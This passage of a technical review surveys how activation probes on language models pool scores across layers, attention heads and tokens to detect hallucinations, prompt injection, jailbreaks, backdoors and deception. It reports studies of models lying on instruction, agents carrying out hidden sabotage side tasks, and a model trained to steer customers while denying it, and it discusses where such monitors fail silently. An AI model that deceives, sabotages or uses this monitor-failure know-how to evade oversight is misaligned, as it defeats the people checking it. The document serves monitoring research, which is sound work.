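|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53.3% | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 65.7% | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 64.4% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
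| Lexical similarity | 61.8% | 44.3% | 57.8% |
| All four pooled | 65.4% | 86.7% | 79.2% |

Pooling mainly protects against choosing the wrong score. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the answers share, was the best single score for two of the models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA. The pooled detector was never far behind the best score on either collection, and on the mixed questions, which are closer to what a deployed model receives, it was ahead by two points on average.

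Pooling gives this protection but catches fewer hallucinations than the best single score when that score is already excellent. On two sets of maths problems, lexical similarity detected no hallucinations at a 10% false alarm rate. The pooled detector still caught between 86% and 93% of them, but the spectral score alone caught 2 to 6.5 percentage points more.

### Fisher's and Stouffer's rules on language models

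As of 2026, very few studies appear to have directly tested Fisher's or Stouffer's rule on the layers or heads of a language model. The best evidence for using Fisher's rule across layers still comes from image classifiers. Researchers have applied conformal methods to language models, as in *SCOPE* (2026), which deals with rejecting unfamiliar requests to language model services. Researchers who combine scores from every layer often train the combination on labelled harm, as in *SoK* (2025), which feeds each layer's scores into a further classifier.

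The closest recent work without labelled attacks is *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which computes one anomaly score from all the layers. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) showed up mostly in early layers. Instructions planted by an attacker showed up in the middle third of the network, and backdoors (hidden triggers added during training) in late layers. This is a good reason to combine layers, since an operator who read only the layers that work best for one of these attacks could easily miss the other two.

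## Measurements of where the signal sits

Summing scores works better when many components respond to a harm, and taking the maximum works better when only a few do, so an operator needs to know how many respond. Several teams have measured this for attention heads, mostly on hallucinations and prompt injection. Some find that a few heads are enough, while others get their best results with at least half the heads in the model.

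### A few heads that stand out

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) measure how much attention each new token gives to the token just before it. In one example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. Most heads in layer 29 gave the preceding token little weight throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a lot, except at the word "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

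The method finds such heads without labels by taking the head in each layer that gives the most weight to the preceding token, averaged over the answer. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the selected head clearly separated good answers from bad ones, while averaging over all the heads in the layer hid most of the difference.

The benefit for detection is less consistent. Vazhentsev and colleagues added head selection to an older detector that sums the logarithms of attention weights, and tested it on 12 datasets. They measured how much the average quality of the answers improves when the least certain ones are removed, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Selecting heads raised the average score across datasets from 0.101 to 0.144. Scores rose on nine datasets, but three account for nearly all of the net gain, and the score on one set of dialogue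 summaries fell by 0.160. On TruthfulQA, the source of the example, the detector scored about −0.02 with or without selection.

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) replaced the selected head with the mean over all heads in an earlier version of the full method, which also uses the model's token probabilities. On a pool of several question datasets, the mean's AUROC was 0.004 to 0.007 higher for five of six models and 0.006 lower for the sixth. On passages that contradict themselves, the selected head did better for Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.709 against 0.696. These differences are too small to favour either rule. Qwen's token probabilities alone gave 0.784 on the pooled data, the same as with the selected head, so the heads added little there.

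The best evidence that the signal sits in a few special heads comes from Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. They study answers that should be based on a text in the prompt. For each head, they define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them. They then find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, and divide that length by the number of answer tokens. A high value means the head connects the answer only weakly to the prompt.

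The heads are ranked by their average value for hallucinated answers minus their average for faithful ones. The same four of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads stood out on all three datasets compared, as did the same three heads of Llama-2-7B. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since three random lists of ten heads out of 1,024 would share only 0.001 heads on average.

Their detector averages at most ten heads, which they choose on a small labelled set and test on other examples. For Mistral-7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on a reading comprehension dataset. The detector also did well with a single head. Many of the selected heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which reproduce earlier text. Researchers can identify these heads without labelled hallucinations. On conversational questions, averaging the top four copying heads gave an AUROC of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B,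 almost the same as the 0.90 for heads chosen with labels. The gap was larger for Mistral-7B, where copying heads gave 0.77 and heads chosen with labels gave 0.89.

Bazarova and colleagues varied the maximum number of heads only from one to ten. Their results show that a few heads are enough, but the other thousand could still contain a useful signal.

### Signals spread over many heads

Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, also look for answers that contradict a supplied passage, but they get their best results with many more heads. One of their head scores is a new token's total attention to the passage. Another measures how far a head's attention to the passage differs from its layer's average. They average each score over windows of eight tokens and feed the averages from all the heads into a logistic regression, with labels from GPT-4o. They train on one dataset of questions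 or summaries and test on three others.

They tried several ways of selecting heads, such as keeping those whose scores correlate most with the labels. The table gives each choice's shortfall, which is how far its AUROC falls below the best any of their methods reached on the same test set, as a percentage averaged over the three sets. The share of heads kept is in brackets.

| Model | Trained on | All heads | Best selection | A smaller selection |
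|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Questions | 6.8 | 2.0 (48%) | 2.8 (20%) |
| Llama-2 7B | Summaries | 2.2 | 2.0 (96%) | 4.8 (46%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Questions | 1.7 | 1.6 (97%) | 2.0 (19%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Summaries | 3.8 | 3.8 (87%) | 4.5 (43%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Questions | 3.9 | 2.2 (77%) | 4.4 (20%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Summaries | 2.0 | 2.0 (95%) | 2.0 (31%) |
| Gemma-2 9B | Questions | 7.5 | 6.6 (50%) | 6.8 (20%) |
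| Gemma-2 9B | Summaries | 8.6 | 5.6 (50%) | 5.9 (10%) |

Matys and colleagues conclude that keeping about half the heads or more works best, but their results vary too little with the number of heads to show that half are needed. The smaller selections were never more than 2.6 points worse than using every head, and they did better in three of the eight cases.

A comparison of individual heads gives more direct evidence of a diffuse signal. Matys and colleagues found that, for most models and datasets, most heads had a higher average score on faithful text than on hallucinated text. In some datasets, almost every head did. Position could explain part of this difference. Attention to the passage falls as the answer gets longer, so if hallucinations tend to come late in an answer, nearly every head's score would be lower on them even if the head didn't respond to the hallucination itself.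 The classifier includes the passage's share of the input to correct for this, but the comparison of averages doesn't correct for it.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated each head's attention is, using its divergence from an even spread over all earlier tokens. The study covers Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on four datasets of factual questions, multi-step questions and school mathematics. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty combines the heads. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.95.

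On trivia questions with Llama-3.2-3B, van Dijk removed the heads with the largest weights and measured detection again. AUROC was 0.858 with every head, 0.853 without the top ten and 0.872 without the top 50. The small rise is probably noise, since the same probe scored 0.835 in the study's main results. If only a few heads carried the signal, removing the top 50 would have eliminated it.

The lasso did not select the same head for all four datasets in any of the three models. The closest was head 2 in layer 31 of Mistral-7B, which it selected for three datasets. Van Dijk also reports that no layer-and-head position recurs across all three models, but this isn't evidence of a diffuse signal, because there is no reason for heads at the same position in separately trained models to have the same function.

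### Detecting an injection and predicting its success

The number of useful heads can differ greatly between two questions about the same attack. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one probe to detect whether a prompt contains an injected instruction and another to predict whether the model will obey it. Both probes score each head much as Kawasaki and Lee do, by how much of the last input token's attention goes to the instruction instead of the data.

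Both probes are logistic regressions with an elastic-net penalty, which combines the lasso's penalty on absolute weights with a penalty on squared weights. On Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, the detection probe keeps about ten heads per task, and the prediction probe typically keeps between 100 and 300. On a summarization task with Mistral-Nemo, the detection probe keeps 7 heads, mostly in early layers, and the prediction probe keeps 149, mainly in middle and late layers.

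These counts exaggerate the difference, because Qin and colleagues set the penalty strength to 1,200 for detection and 20 for prediction. They did so because raising the strength on a sentiment task made prediction gradually worse, while detection kept an AUROC of 1.000 with far fewer heads. Detection therefore needs only a few heads, but many other heads could do the same job. Small changes to the head-score formula altered the number of heads kept for detection, from 7 to 16, without affecting the AUROC.

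Nearly all the detection weights are negative, meaning attention shifts from the instruction to the data when there is an injection. The prediction weights are about evenly split between positive and negative, so a plain mean would probably cancel much of their signal, as it would for the heads that Kawasaki and Lee found moving in opposite directions under attack. The signs are only a rough guide, though, because a regression can also give a head a negative weight to cancel noise it shares with another head.

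### Deception and directions within a layer

The same issue arises in research on deception, where the components are directions in the residual stream, each a weighted combination of the numbers in one layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, system prompts told the models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely.

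Kumar used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, then trained classifiers on the top few. A single direction gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model. Five directions gave 0.91 to 0.99, and ten gave at least 0.977. Kumar concludes that deception can be recovered only from "distributed sub-threshold features", meaning many directions that are each too weak to stand out.

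This conclusion depends on how Kumar ranked the directions. A linear probe also reads a single direction, given by its weights, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same data. So one direction is enough if it is chosen using labels. That direction is not among those along which the data varies most, so an operator with only clean data would have trouble finding it.

The direction that works also changes with the data. Kumar tested the probes on eight unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk and formal academic prose, and the average AUROC for the largest model fell to 0.485. Training on four of the styles raised it to 0.983 on the other four. But the probes may detect the instruction to lie more than lying itself, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie, possibly in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive.

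In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) show how redundant such a signal can be. They fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process. The number of directions they found that encode deception ranged from 20 in Qwen 3B to nearly 100 in Qwen 14B.

Some of these directions are more useful than others on new data. According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, the directions that a probe weights most heavily often encode surface features of its training set. In the paper's experiments, a language model picked out directions that seemed to represent deception more abstractly. Choosing directions this way closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal choice of directions on one test, but only 25% on another.

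### Why the counts disagree

The studies measure different things and look for different kinds of error. Few heads give the preceding token much weight, so few can show the drop that Vazhentsev and colleagues look for, and their signal is almost bound to be sparse. Every head's attention is concentrated to some degree, so van Dijk's score can detect a change in any of them. Bazarova and colleagues look for answers that don't follow from a supplied text, which makes heads that copy from the text obvious candidates. A false answer from memory need not affect those heads.

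Choosing and testing heads on the same data favours heads that do well by chance. The same happens with layers, but the effect is larger with 1,024 heads than with 32 layers. If every head is useless and their errors are independent, the best of the 1,024 will typically have an AUROC of about 0.9 on ten correct and ten incorrect answers, 0.63 on 100 of each, and 0.54 on 1,000 of each.

Bazarova and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on separate examples, and Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid it by selecting heads without labels. Matys and colleagues do not, because they picked the best selection method for each model by its results on the test sets. In five of the eight cases, the chosen method's advantage over using every head was less than one point, which could easily be luck.

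Sparse penalties can cause the opposite problem by making a stable set of heads look unstable. If two heads have identical scores, the lasso penalty is the same whether one head has a weight of 2 or each has a weight of 1. If they are nearly identical, chance differences in the training sample determine which one the lasso keeps. Suppose the same 50 heads carry the signal in four datasets, and the lasso keeps a random ten of them each time. The expected number it keeps in all four is 50 × (1/5)⁴ = 0.08. Van Dijk's finding that no head recurs could therefore come from the lasso, even if the same heads carry the signal in every dataset. The squared part of the elastic net penalty tends to spread weight across similar heads, but Qin and colleagues put 90% of the penalty on the absolute-value part.

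The heads that matter may also differ between datasets. A signal can be sparse in each dataset and still involve many heads overall, which would help explain why Matys and colleagues do well with large selections of heads when they test on unfamiliar datasets. An operator who picks ten heads for one kind of harm could then miss another kind completely.

The most plausible reading is that a few heads respond strongly to hallucinations and many others respond more weakly, with much of the information repeated between them. This would explain why one head can work well and why removing the top 50 does no damage. The pattern also resembles the uneven response across channels in image classifiers. But most of this evidence is about factual errors in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it is a weak guide to where larger models carry signs of other harms.

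### What to measure for a given monitor

These studies rank heads by averages or weights computed over many inputs, but a pooling rule has to work on one input at a time. Suppose harmful inputs raise each of 100 independent heads by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. A heat map of average shifts would look the same whether every harmful input raises every head by 0.05 or each input raises just one head by 5, and a different head each time. In the first case, no rule would detect much. In the second, taking the maximum across heads would detect about 90% of the harmful inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

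To tell them apart, an operator can count, for each harmful input, the heads that score above their own 99th percentile on clean data. With 1,024 heads, about ten exceed that threshold on an average clean input, but correlation between heads makes the number vary widely, so the operator should compare the counts with those on clean inputs. How far each head exceeds its threshold also matters, because a single head far above its usual range adds only one to the count.

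A second measurement shows whether the signal is sparse, redundant or diffuse. The operator ranks the heads on half of the harmful examples, then measures the detection rate on the other half using the top 1, 10, 100 and so on, and also using all the heads except the top ones. Thresholds are set on clean data. If the top ten heads detect the harm and the rest do not, the signal is sparse. If both groups detect it, the signal is redundant, and the choice of heads matters less. If detection keeps improving with more heads, the signal is diffuse. Ranking each head separately works better here than using lasso weights, because lasso can leave out good heads that resemble others.

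Ranking the heads requires a lot of data when the signal is weak. With 100 harmful examples, the estimate of each head's average shift has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations. The largest estimate among 1,024 heads that carry no signal would then be about 0.32, as large as the real shifts in a typical diffuse signal.

The operator should repeat the test with whole kinds of harm held out, ranking the heads on some attacks and testing them on others. A small set of heads that works only on the attacks used to choose it is a poor basis for a general alarm.

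The most direct test is to compute the mean, Fisher's sum and the maximum over all heads, set each rule's threshold on the same clean inputs, and compare detection rates on harmful examples not used in the design. None of the head-level studies above included this comparison. This comparison needs far fewer labelled examples than ranking a thousand heads, because 200 harmful inputs are enough to estimate each detection rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

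## Benchmarks of trained probes that combine layers

An operator with labelled examples of harm can learn a weight for each layer instead of choosing a fixed pooling rule. An operator who knows exactly how scores are distributed under one kind of harm also knows the best rule for detecting it.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a set of component scores is their probability density among harmful inputs divided by their density among clean ones. A ratio of 20 means that harmful inputs produce such scores 20 times as often as clean inputs do. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that an alarm that goes off when this ratio exceeds a threshold detects at least as many harmful inputs as any other alarm with the same false-alarm rate. The result applies to one known kind of harm, so it doesn't conflict with Birnbaum's proof that no rule is best against every kind.

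Suppose the clean scores are normal with mean 0 and covariance Σ, and harm adds a fixed shift μ without changing the covariance. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for scores x is then

μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

The second term is the same for every input, so the best pooled score is a weighted sum with weights

w = Σ⁻¹μ

Harm shifts this sum by √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) standard deviations. If the components are independent, each standardised score's weight equals its shift. If the shifts are also equal, the result is Stouffer's rule.

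If harm changes the covariance too, the likelihood ratio also contains squares and products of the scores, and a weighted sum is no longer the best rule. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, show that the same weights still give the best weighted sum at every false-alarm rate if the clean and harmful covariances are proportional. When the scores are normal but the covariances are not proportional, they replace Σ with the sum of the two covariances. *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* restates this formula. Kawasaki and Lee's weights for attention heads follow it with all correlations set to zero.

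### Two correlated layers

Suppose two layers have standardised scores with a correlation of 0.9, and harm raises the first score by 1.0 and the second by 0.5. The table compares four ways to weight the two scores. Separation is the distance between the average pooled score for clean cases and the average for harmful ones, in standard deviations.

| Weights | Separation | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms |
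|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.77 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Proportional to the shifts (1 and 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 7% |
| First layer only | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Optimal (1 and −0.73) | 1.36 | 0.83 | 17% |

The equal-weight mean does worse than the first layer alone. Averaging lowers the shift from 1.0 to 0.75 but lowers the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.97, because the two layers share so much noise.

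The optimal weight on the second layer is negative, although harm raises that layer's score. The two scores normally move together, so their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Harm widens the difference by 0.5, or 1.12 standard deviations, so subtracting the second score from the first works better than using the first alone. The optimal combination also uses the sum of the scores, which has a separation of 0.77. Because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated, the combined separation is √(0.77² + 1.12²) ≈ 1.36.

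*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which one channel contains a signal plus a disturbance and the other contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the second gets a weight as large as the first's despite carrying no signal. Learned weights are therefore a poor guide to which layers carry the evidence. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which discusses the same problem in brain imaging, suggests interpreting only a decoder's accuracy.

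*Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) gives a formula for when the sign flips. In the two-layer example, the weaker layer's weight is negative if its shift is smaller than the correlation times the stronger layer's shift. At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker layer gets no weight. In simulations for *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, combining measurements helped less as they became more correlated. Correlation always has this effect when the shifts are equal, but when they are unequal, a very high correlation helps because it makes the difference between layers informative.

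This gain depends on the correlation staying the same. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.5 when new users arrive, the separation with the old weights falls to 0.71, and an alarm set for 1% false alarms goes off on 11% of clean inputs. With equal weights, the false-alarm rate would instead fall from 1% to 0.4%. Small training sets cause a similar problem, since the gastric study also found that weights estimated from them varied widely.

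*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) predicts large weights of opposite sign whenever two features are highly correlated, as most neighbouring layers of the residual stream are. Penalising large weights limits the risk. If the operator adds 0.1 to each layer's variance before computing the weights, the separation is still 1.29, and the same drop in correlation raises the false-alarm rate to 6% instead of 11%. Most trained probes use logistic regression with a penalty of this kind, which learns the weights directly, without an estimate of Σ.

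### Stacked probes on harmful prompts

Sim and Park compared several ways of combining layers to separate safe from unsafe prompts, using nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. They trained on 70% of the prompts, tested on the rest, and repeated this with three random splits.

Two of the methods use stacking, which feeds every layer's score into a second logistic regression. In the linear stack, each layer's score comes from its own logistic regression. In the class-mean stack, the score is the activation's position along the line from the average unsafe activation to the average safe one. This score uses the difference between the two averages but ignores the covariance within each layer.

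The paper's own method, Geometry-Lite, scores each layer with a logistic regression, by distance to the two class averages, and by distance to the eight nearest examples of each class. It summarizes how each of these three scores changes across the layers with 13 numbers, then feeds all 39 numbers into a final logistic regression. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Method | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 3% | At 5% |
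|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 34.1% | 56.4% | 68.7% |
| Class-mean stack | 0.911 | 28.0% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| Linear stack | 0.954 | 38.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 75.0% |

The single layer is a fair baseline because Sim and Park chose it using only training data. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the linear stack alone provides 7.7 points of Geometry-Lite's 7.9-point gain over that layer. The class-mean stack uses every layer but has a lower average AUROC than one good layer, so stacking did not make up for weaker layer scores.

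Geometry-Lite's most useful summaries resemble the standard pooling rules. They include the score of the most unsafe-looking layer (a maximum), the share of layers on the unsafe side of the boundary (a vote), and the total distance by which layers cross to that side (a sum that ignores safe-looking layers). The seven summaries in this group, computed for each of the three kinds of score, reach an AUROC of 0.954 on their own, while summaries of movement from layer to layer reach only 0.900. A few pooled statistics therefore do about as well as a separate weight for every layer. Sim and Park did not test a plain mean of the linear scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain over a single layer requires learned weights.

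The advantage shrinks on harder prompts. Sim and Park chose three benchmarks in advance, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, because they contain real users' prompts, human labels or preference data. On these, Geometry-Lite's detection rate was 4.9 points higher than the best single layer's at 5% false alarms. At 1% false alarms, the single layer detected 20.0%, the linear stack 18.7% and Geometry-Lite 20.6%. The differences at 1% are much smaller than the variation between models and random splits, so there is no sign that combining layers helps with hard prompts at a strict threshold.

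### When the benchmark changes

Sim and Park also trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The table gives the AUROC for each held-out benchmark, averaged over the nine models.

| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Class-mean stack | Linear stack | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 | 0.900 | 0.903 |
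| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.898 |

When the test prompts come from a new source, every method does worse on average, and the single layer drops the most. The linear stack's lead over the single layer grows from 0.013 to 0.047, so combining layers helps more in this setting. The class-mean stack, which was far behind, catches up with the linear stack.

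To explain this, Sim and Park measured how well the late layers separated the two classes before any stacking. For the three hard benchmarks, the separation with logistic regression was 2.80 on the training benchmarks and 0.85 on the held-out one. With class-mean scores, it was 1.06 and 0.95. Some of the drop for logistic regression is ordinary overfitting, which would also appear on new prompts from the training benchmarks, because Sim and Park measured the training separation on the same prompts they had used to fit the probes. The held-out figures are a fair comparison, and on those logistic regression no longer separates the classes better than class-mean scores.

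Simpler scores also did better at a practical false-alarm rate of 5%. With a hard benchmark held out, a version of Geometry-Lite that used only distances to the class averages detected 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full method. This fits the two-layer example, where the weights that do best on familiar data by exploiting the covariance also lose the most when the correlation changes.

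### Averaging layers or reading them together

A stack reduces each layer to one score, then combines the scores. A joint probe takes the activations of several layers as input, so it can use combinations that no single layer's score captures. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared joint probes with plain averaging on models as large as several hundred billion parameters or more.

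They trained the probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents also have a hidden side task, such as sabotage. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. "No" would be a lie if the agent was pursuing a side task. They scored the answers "No" and "Yes" with the probe and used the difference as the step's score.

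All the probes read the same six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. Two of them compute a probability from each layer and take the mean. The linear ensemble does this with a logistic regression fitted to each layer at one token, and the MLP ensemble uses a small neural network for each layer instead. Both can drop a layer whose probe barely learns, but neither ever did, so both take a plain average of all six.

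The other two probes process the layers jointly. EFC joins the six layers' activations at each token into one vector, compresses it to 64 numbers, and computes its score from the averages and covariances of these numbers across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers.

On most of the larger models, the four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, one of the three largest in the study.

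| Probe | Layers | Tokens read | Trained parameters | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Averaged | One | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | Averaged | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| EFC | Joint | Last user and assistant turns | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Axial | Joint | Last user and assistant turns | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The 0.09 gap between the linear ensemble and the joint probes overstates the benefit of reading layers together. The MLP ensemble closes 0.05 of that gap by scoring each layer more flexibly, while still averaging over layers. The joint probes also use many more tokens, so the comparison can't show how much of the remaining 0.04 comes from reading layers together.

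Why Kimi K3 is different is also unclear. Its chat format keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, while the other models' formats remove it. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning for Nemotron-3, joint probes had no advantage on that model. They still recommend joint probes, which also did consistently better in a test where a hint had led the model to change its answer.

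For most of these models, though, a plain mean of the scores from six trained probes was nearly as good. The setup favoured averaging because every layer's probe was trained on labels and every score was a probability, so no layer could dominate the mean just by having scores on a larger scale.

### Learned gates over tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train the pooling itself. Their probe first combines the activations of all the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into a single vector for a linear classifier. They tested three ways of combining, and used the same one in both stages:

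- Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each number in the vectors.
- A learned gate gives each vector xᵢ a score sᵢ = tanh(wᵀxᵢ), where w is a learned vector, and takes a weighted average with weights proportional to exp(sᵢ). The weights can differ from one input to the next.
- Multi-head attention lets the vectors exchange information before averaging, as in a transformer.

The probes add about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million trained parameters to Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct and approach 100 only when both are high.

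| Test set | Model | Direct pooling | Learned gate | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| ToxicChat | GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| ToxicChat | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| ToxicChat, trained on WildGuardMix | Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3 | 64.8 | 72.9 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row. But each method changes token pooling and layer pooling together, so the results don't show how much either stage contributes. Much of the gain could come from choosing tokens, since a toxic phrase can take up a small part of a long prompt.

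Meyoyan and Del Corro argue that the evidence is spread over many layers, partly because no single layer dominated the gate's weights. But their formula almost guarantees that no layer will dominate. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another. With 28 layers plus the token embeddings, no layer can get more than 21% of the weight, even if it holds all the evidence. The weights also can't be negative, so the gate can't subtract one layer's noise from another's as the optimal weights do in the two-layer example.

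The last row of the table seems to conflict with Sim and Park's results, because the most flexible method loses the least on a new dataset. It drops 11.6 points on ToxicChat, compared with 20.2 for direct pooling. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, shows the same pattern, so the threshold isn't the cause. But the two studies vary different parts of the probe. Sim and Park changed how each layer is scored, while these three probes all end in the same kind of trained classifier and differ only in its input. WildGuardMix is also large and varied, with about 89,000 examples, which makes a flexible probe less likely to fit the quirks of one source.

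The extra flexibility adds running time. In a test that generated one token per prompt, the model took 26 milliseconds alone, 31 with the gate and 40 with attention. When a separate safety model ran first, the total was between 88 and 123 milliseconds.

### Where to read within a layer

Most of these probes read the residual stream, but a probe can also read what a layer's attention or MLP adds to it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) compared all three on requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Its probe joins the activations of every layer into one vector and applies a single linear classifier at each token. The paper measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates.

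For chemical weapons, reading the MLP outputs instead of the residual stream raised this measure by 12 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 6.6 on Qwen3 8B and 10.9 on Gemma 2 9B. The gains were smaller for biology. Attention outputs were best on Llama (1.5 points above the residual stream) and Gemma (2.4 points above), and MLP outputs were best on Qwen (3.6 points above).

He and colleagues' conclusion that the residual stream consistently does worse is true only when it is compared with the better of attention outputs and MLP outputs. On Llama, attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points in biology and MLP outputs by 3.5, so the residual stream beat MLP outputs by 2. Whether attention or MLP outputs work best depends on the model and the harm, and He and colleagues chose between them by comparing results for each domain. An operator facing a new kind of harm would have to guess or read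 both.

A probe that reads the residual stream at every layer has nearly the same information as one that reads the attention and MLP outputs directly, so its weaker performance is surprising at first. Subtracting one layer's stream from the next gives exactly what the layer added, although the attention and MLP parts remain mixed together. But to do this subtraction, the probe has to learn large weights of opposite sign on two almost identical inputs, and training with small steps and early stopping tends to find smaller weights first. A probe that reads the outputs directly doesn't have to learn the subtraction, which may explain much of the gain. Reading the outputs would also suit harms that only a few parts of the network respond to, such as sycophancy, whose signal was strong in a small subset of heads.

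### Harms outside the training data

The main objection to learned weights is that they fit the harms in the training set and may miss others. In the two-layer example, suppose a new kind of harm raises only the second layer's score, by 1. That layer has a negative weight, so the pooled score averages 1.55 standard deviations lower than for clean inputs, and the alarm almost never goes off. The equal-weight mean detects 3.5% of these inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the new harm raises both scores by 1, the learned weights detect 4% and the mean 10%.

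An operator might not notice such a failure, because the monitor's output on known harms would not change. Meyoyan and Del Corro acknowledge that their probes "may fail silently on novel harm categories" and say that a separate safety model may still be necessary where threats change quickly.

One remedy is to train on more varied data. A probe trained on examples of many harms is less likely to learn a weight that helps detect one harm but hides another. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Nearly all of their training conversations come from simple or artificial settings, yet probes trained on them detected sabotage by agents with AUROCs of up to 0.987. They increased the training set from 3,000 examples to about 153,000, and performance was still improving at the full size. This improvement reflects the amount of data more than its variety, though, because training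 sets of every size drew equally from all 28 sources.

The result also depends on the added question, which makes a sabotaging agent's denial a lie, and the probes learned to detect lies. One probe can cover many harms this way, but each harm needs a question that fits it. On BashArena, a second test with longer tasks, general questions produced too many false alarms, so the researchers asked directly about a hidden side task.

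A probe can also fail when the model doesn't represent its denial as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. It flagged only 2% of the same denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer, for whom the model behaved normally.

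The held-out benchmarks are weaker evidence against the objection. On average, the linear stack still beat a single layer on all seven, so learning weights over many layers did not make the probe more fragile than relying on one. But the benchmarks all contain broadly similar kinds of unsafe prompts. They test whether a probe works on a new collection of prompts, which is easier than detecting a kind of harm absent from the training data.

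An operator can also split the false-alarm budget between the learned probe and a second alarm trained only on clean data. The split lowers detection of known harms by only a few points, so its value depends on how well the second alarm detects unfamiliar harm. The second alarm would add almost nothing in cases like the two tasks where Llama had learned to misbehave but EleutherAI's pooled anomaly scores were close to chance.

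## Pooling over tokens and monitors in production

A probe can combine every layer's activations at a token into one score, but a conversation contains thousands of tokens, sometimes a million. The monitor must then pool the token scores to determine whether to raise an alarm. Research teams have disagreed about whether a mean or a maximum works better.

### Six ways to pool tokens

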